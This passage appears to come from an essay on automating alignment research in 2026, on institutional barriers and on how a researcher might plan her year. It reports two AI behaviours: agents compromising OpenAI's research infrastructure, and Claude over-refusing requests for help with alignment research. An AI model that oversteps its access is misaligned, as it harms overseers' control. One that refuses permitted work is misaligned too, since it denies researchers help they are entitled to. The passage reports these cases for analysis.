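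Several events of 2026 fit this view. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions, and one kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI research. Africa reports that Claude refuses too many requests for help with alignment research. In each case, a capable model existed, but a security rule, a company's policy or the model's own training limited the research it could do.

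Such barriers don't explain everything. Chen and colleagues got results on ten failures with a small team and modest computing power per attempt, and published their code for others to use. Better institutions also wouldn't have stopped Kirgis and colleagues' agents from abandoning good ideas after a few hours. The position paper's argument is probably strongest for the stage after the research, when somebody has to check many results and a company has to act on them.

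This is a reason for a researcher planning her year not to wait for better models, whether she means to formulate problems or to execute. It may also favour building a team that can supervise agents and check their work, rather than doing either herself. If she does formulate problems, she has a reason to do it early, because other researchers need time to find the flaws in a benchmark and agree that it measures the right thing. They may not have that time if most of the work arrives within a few months.
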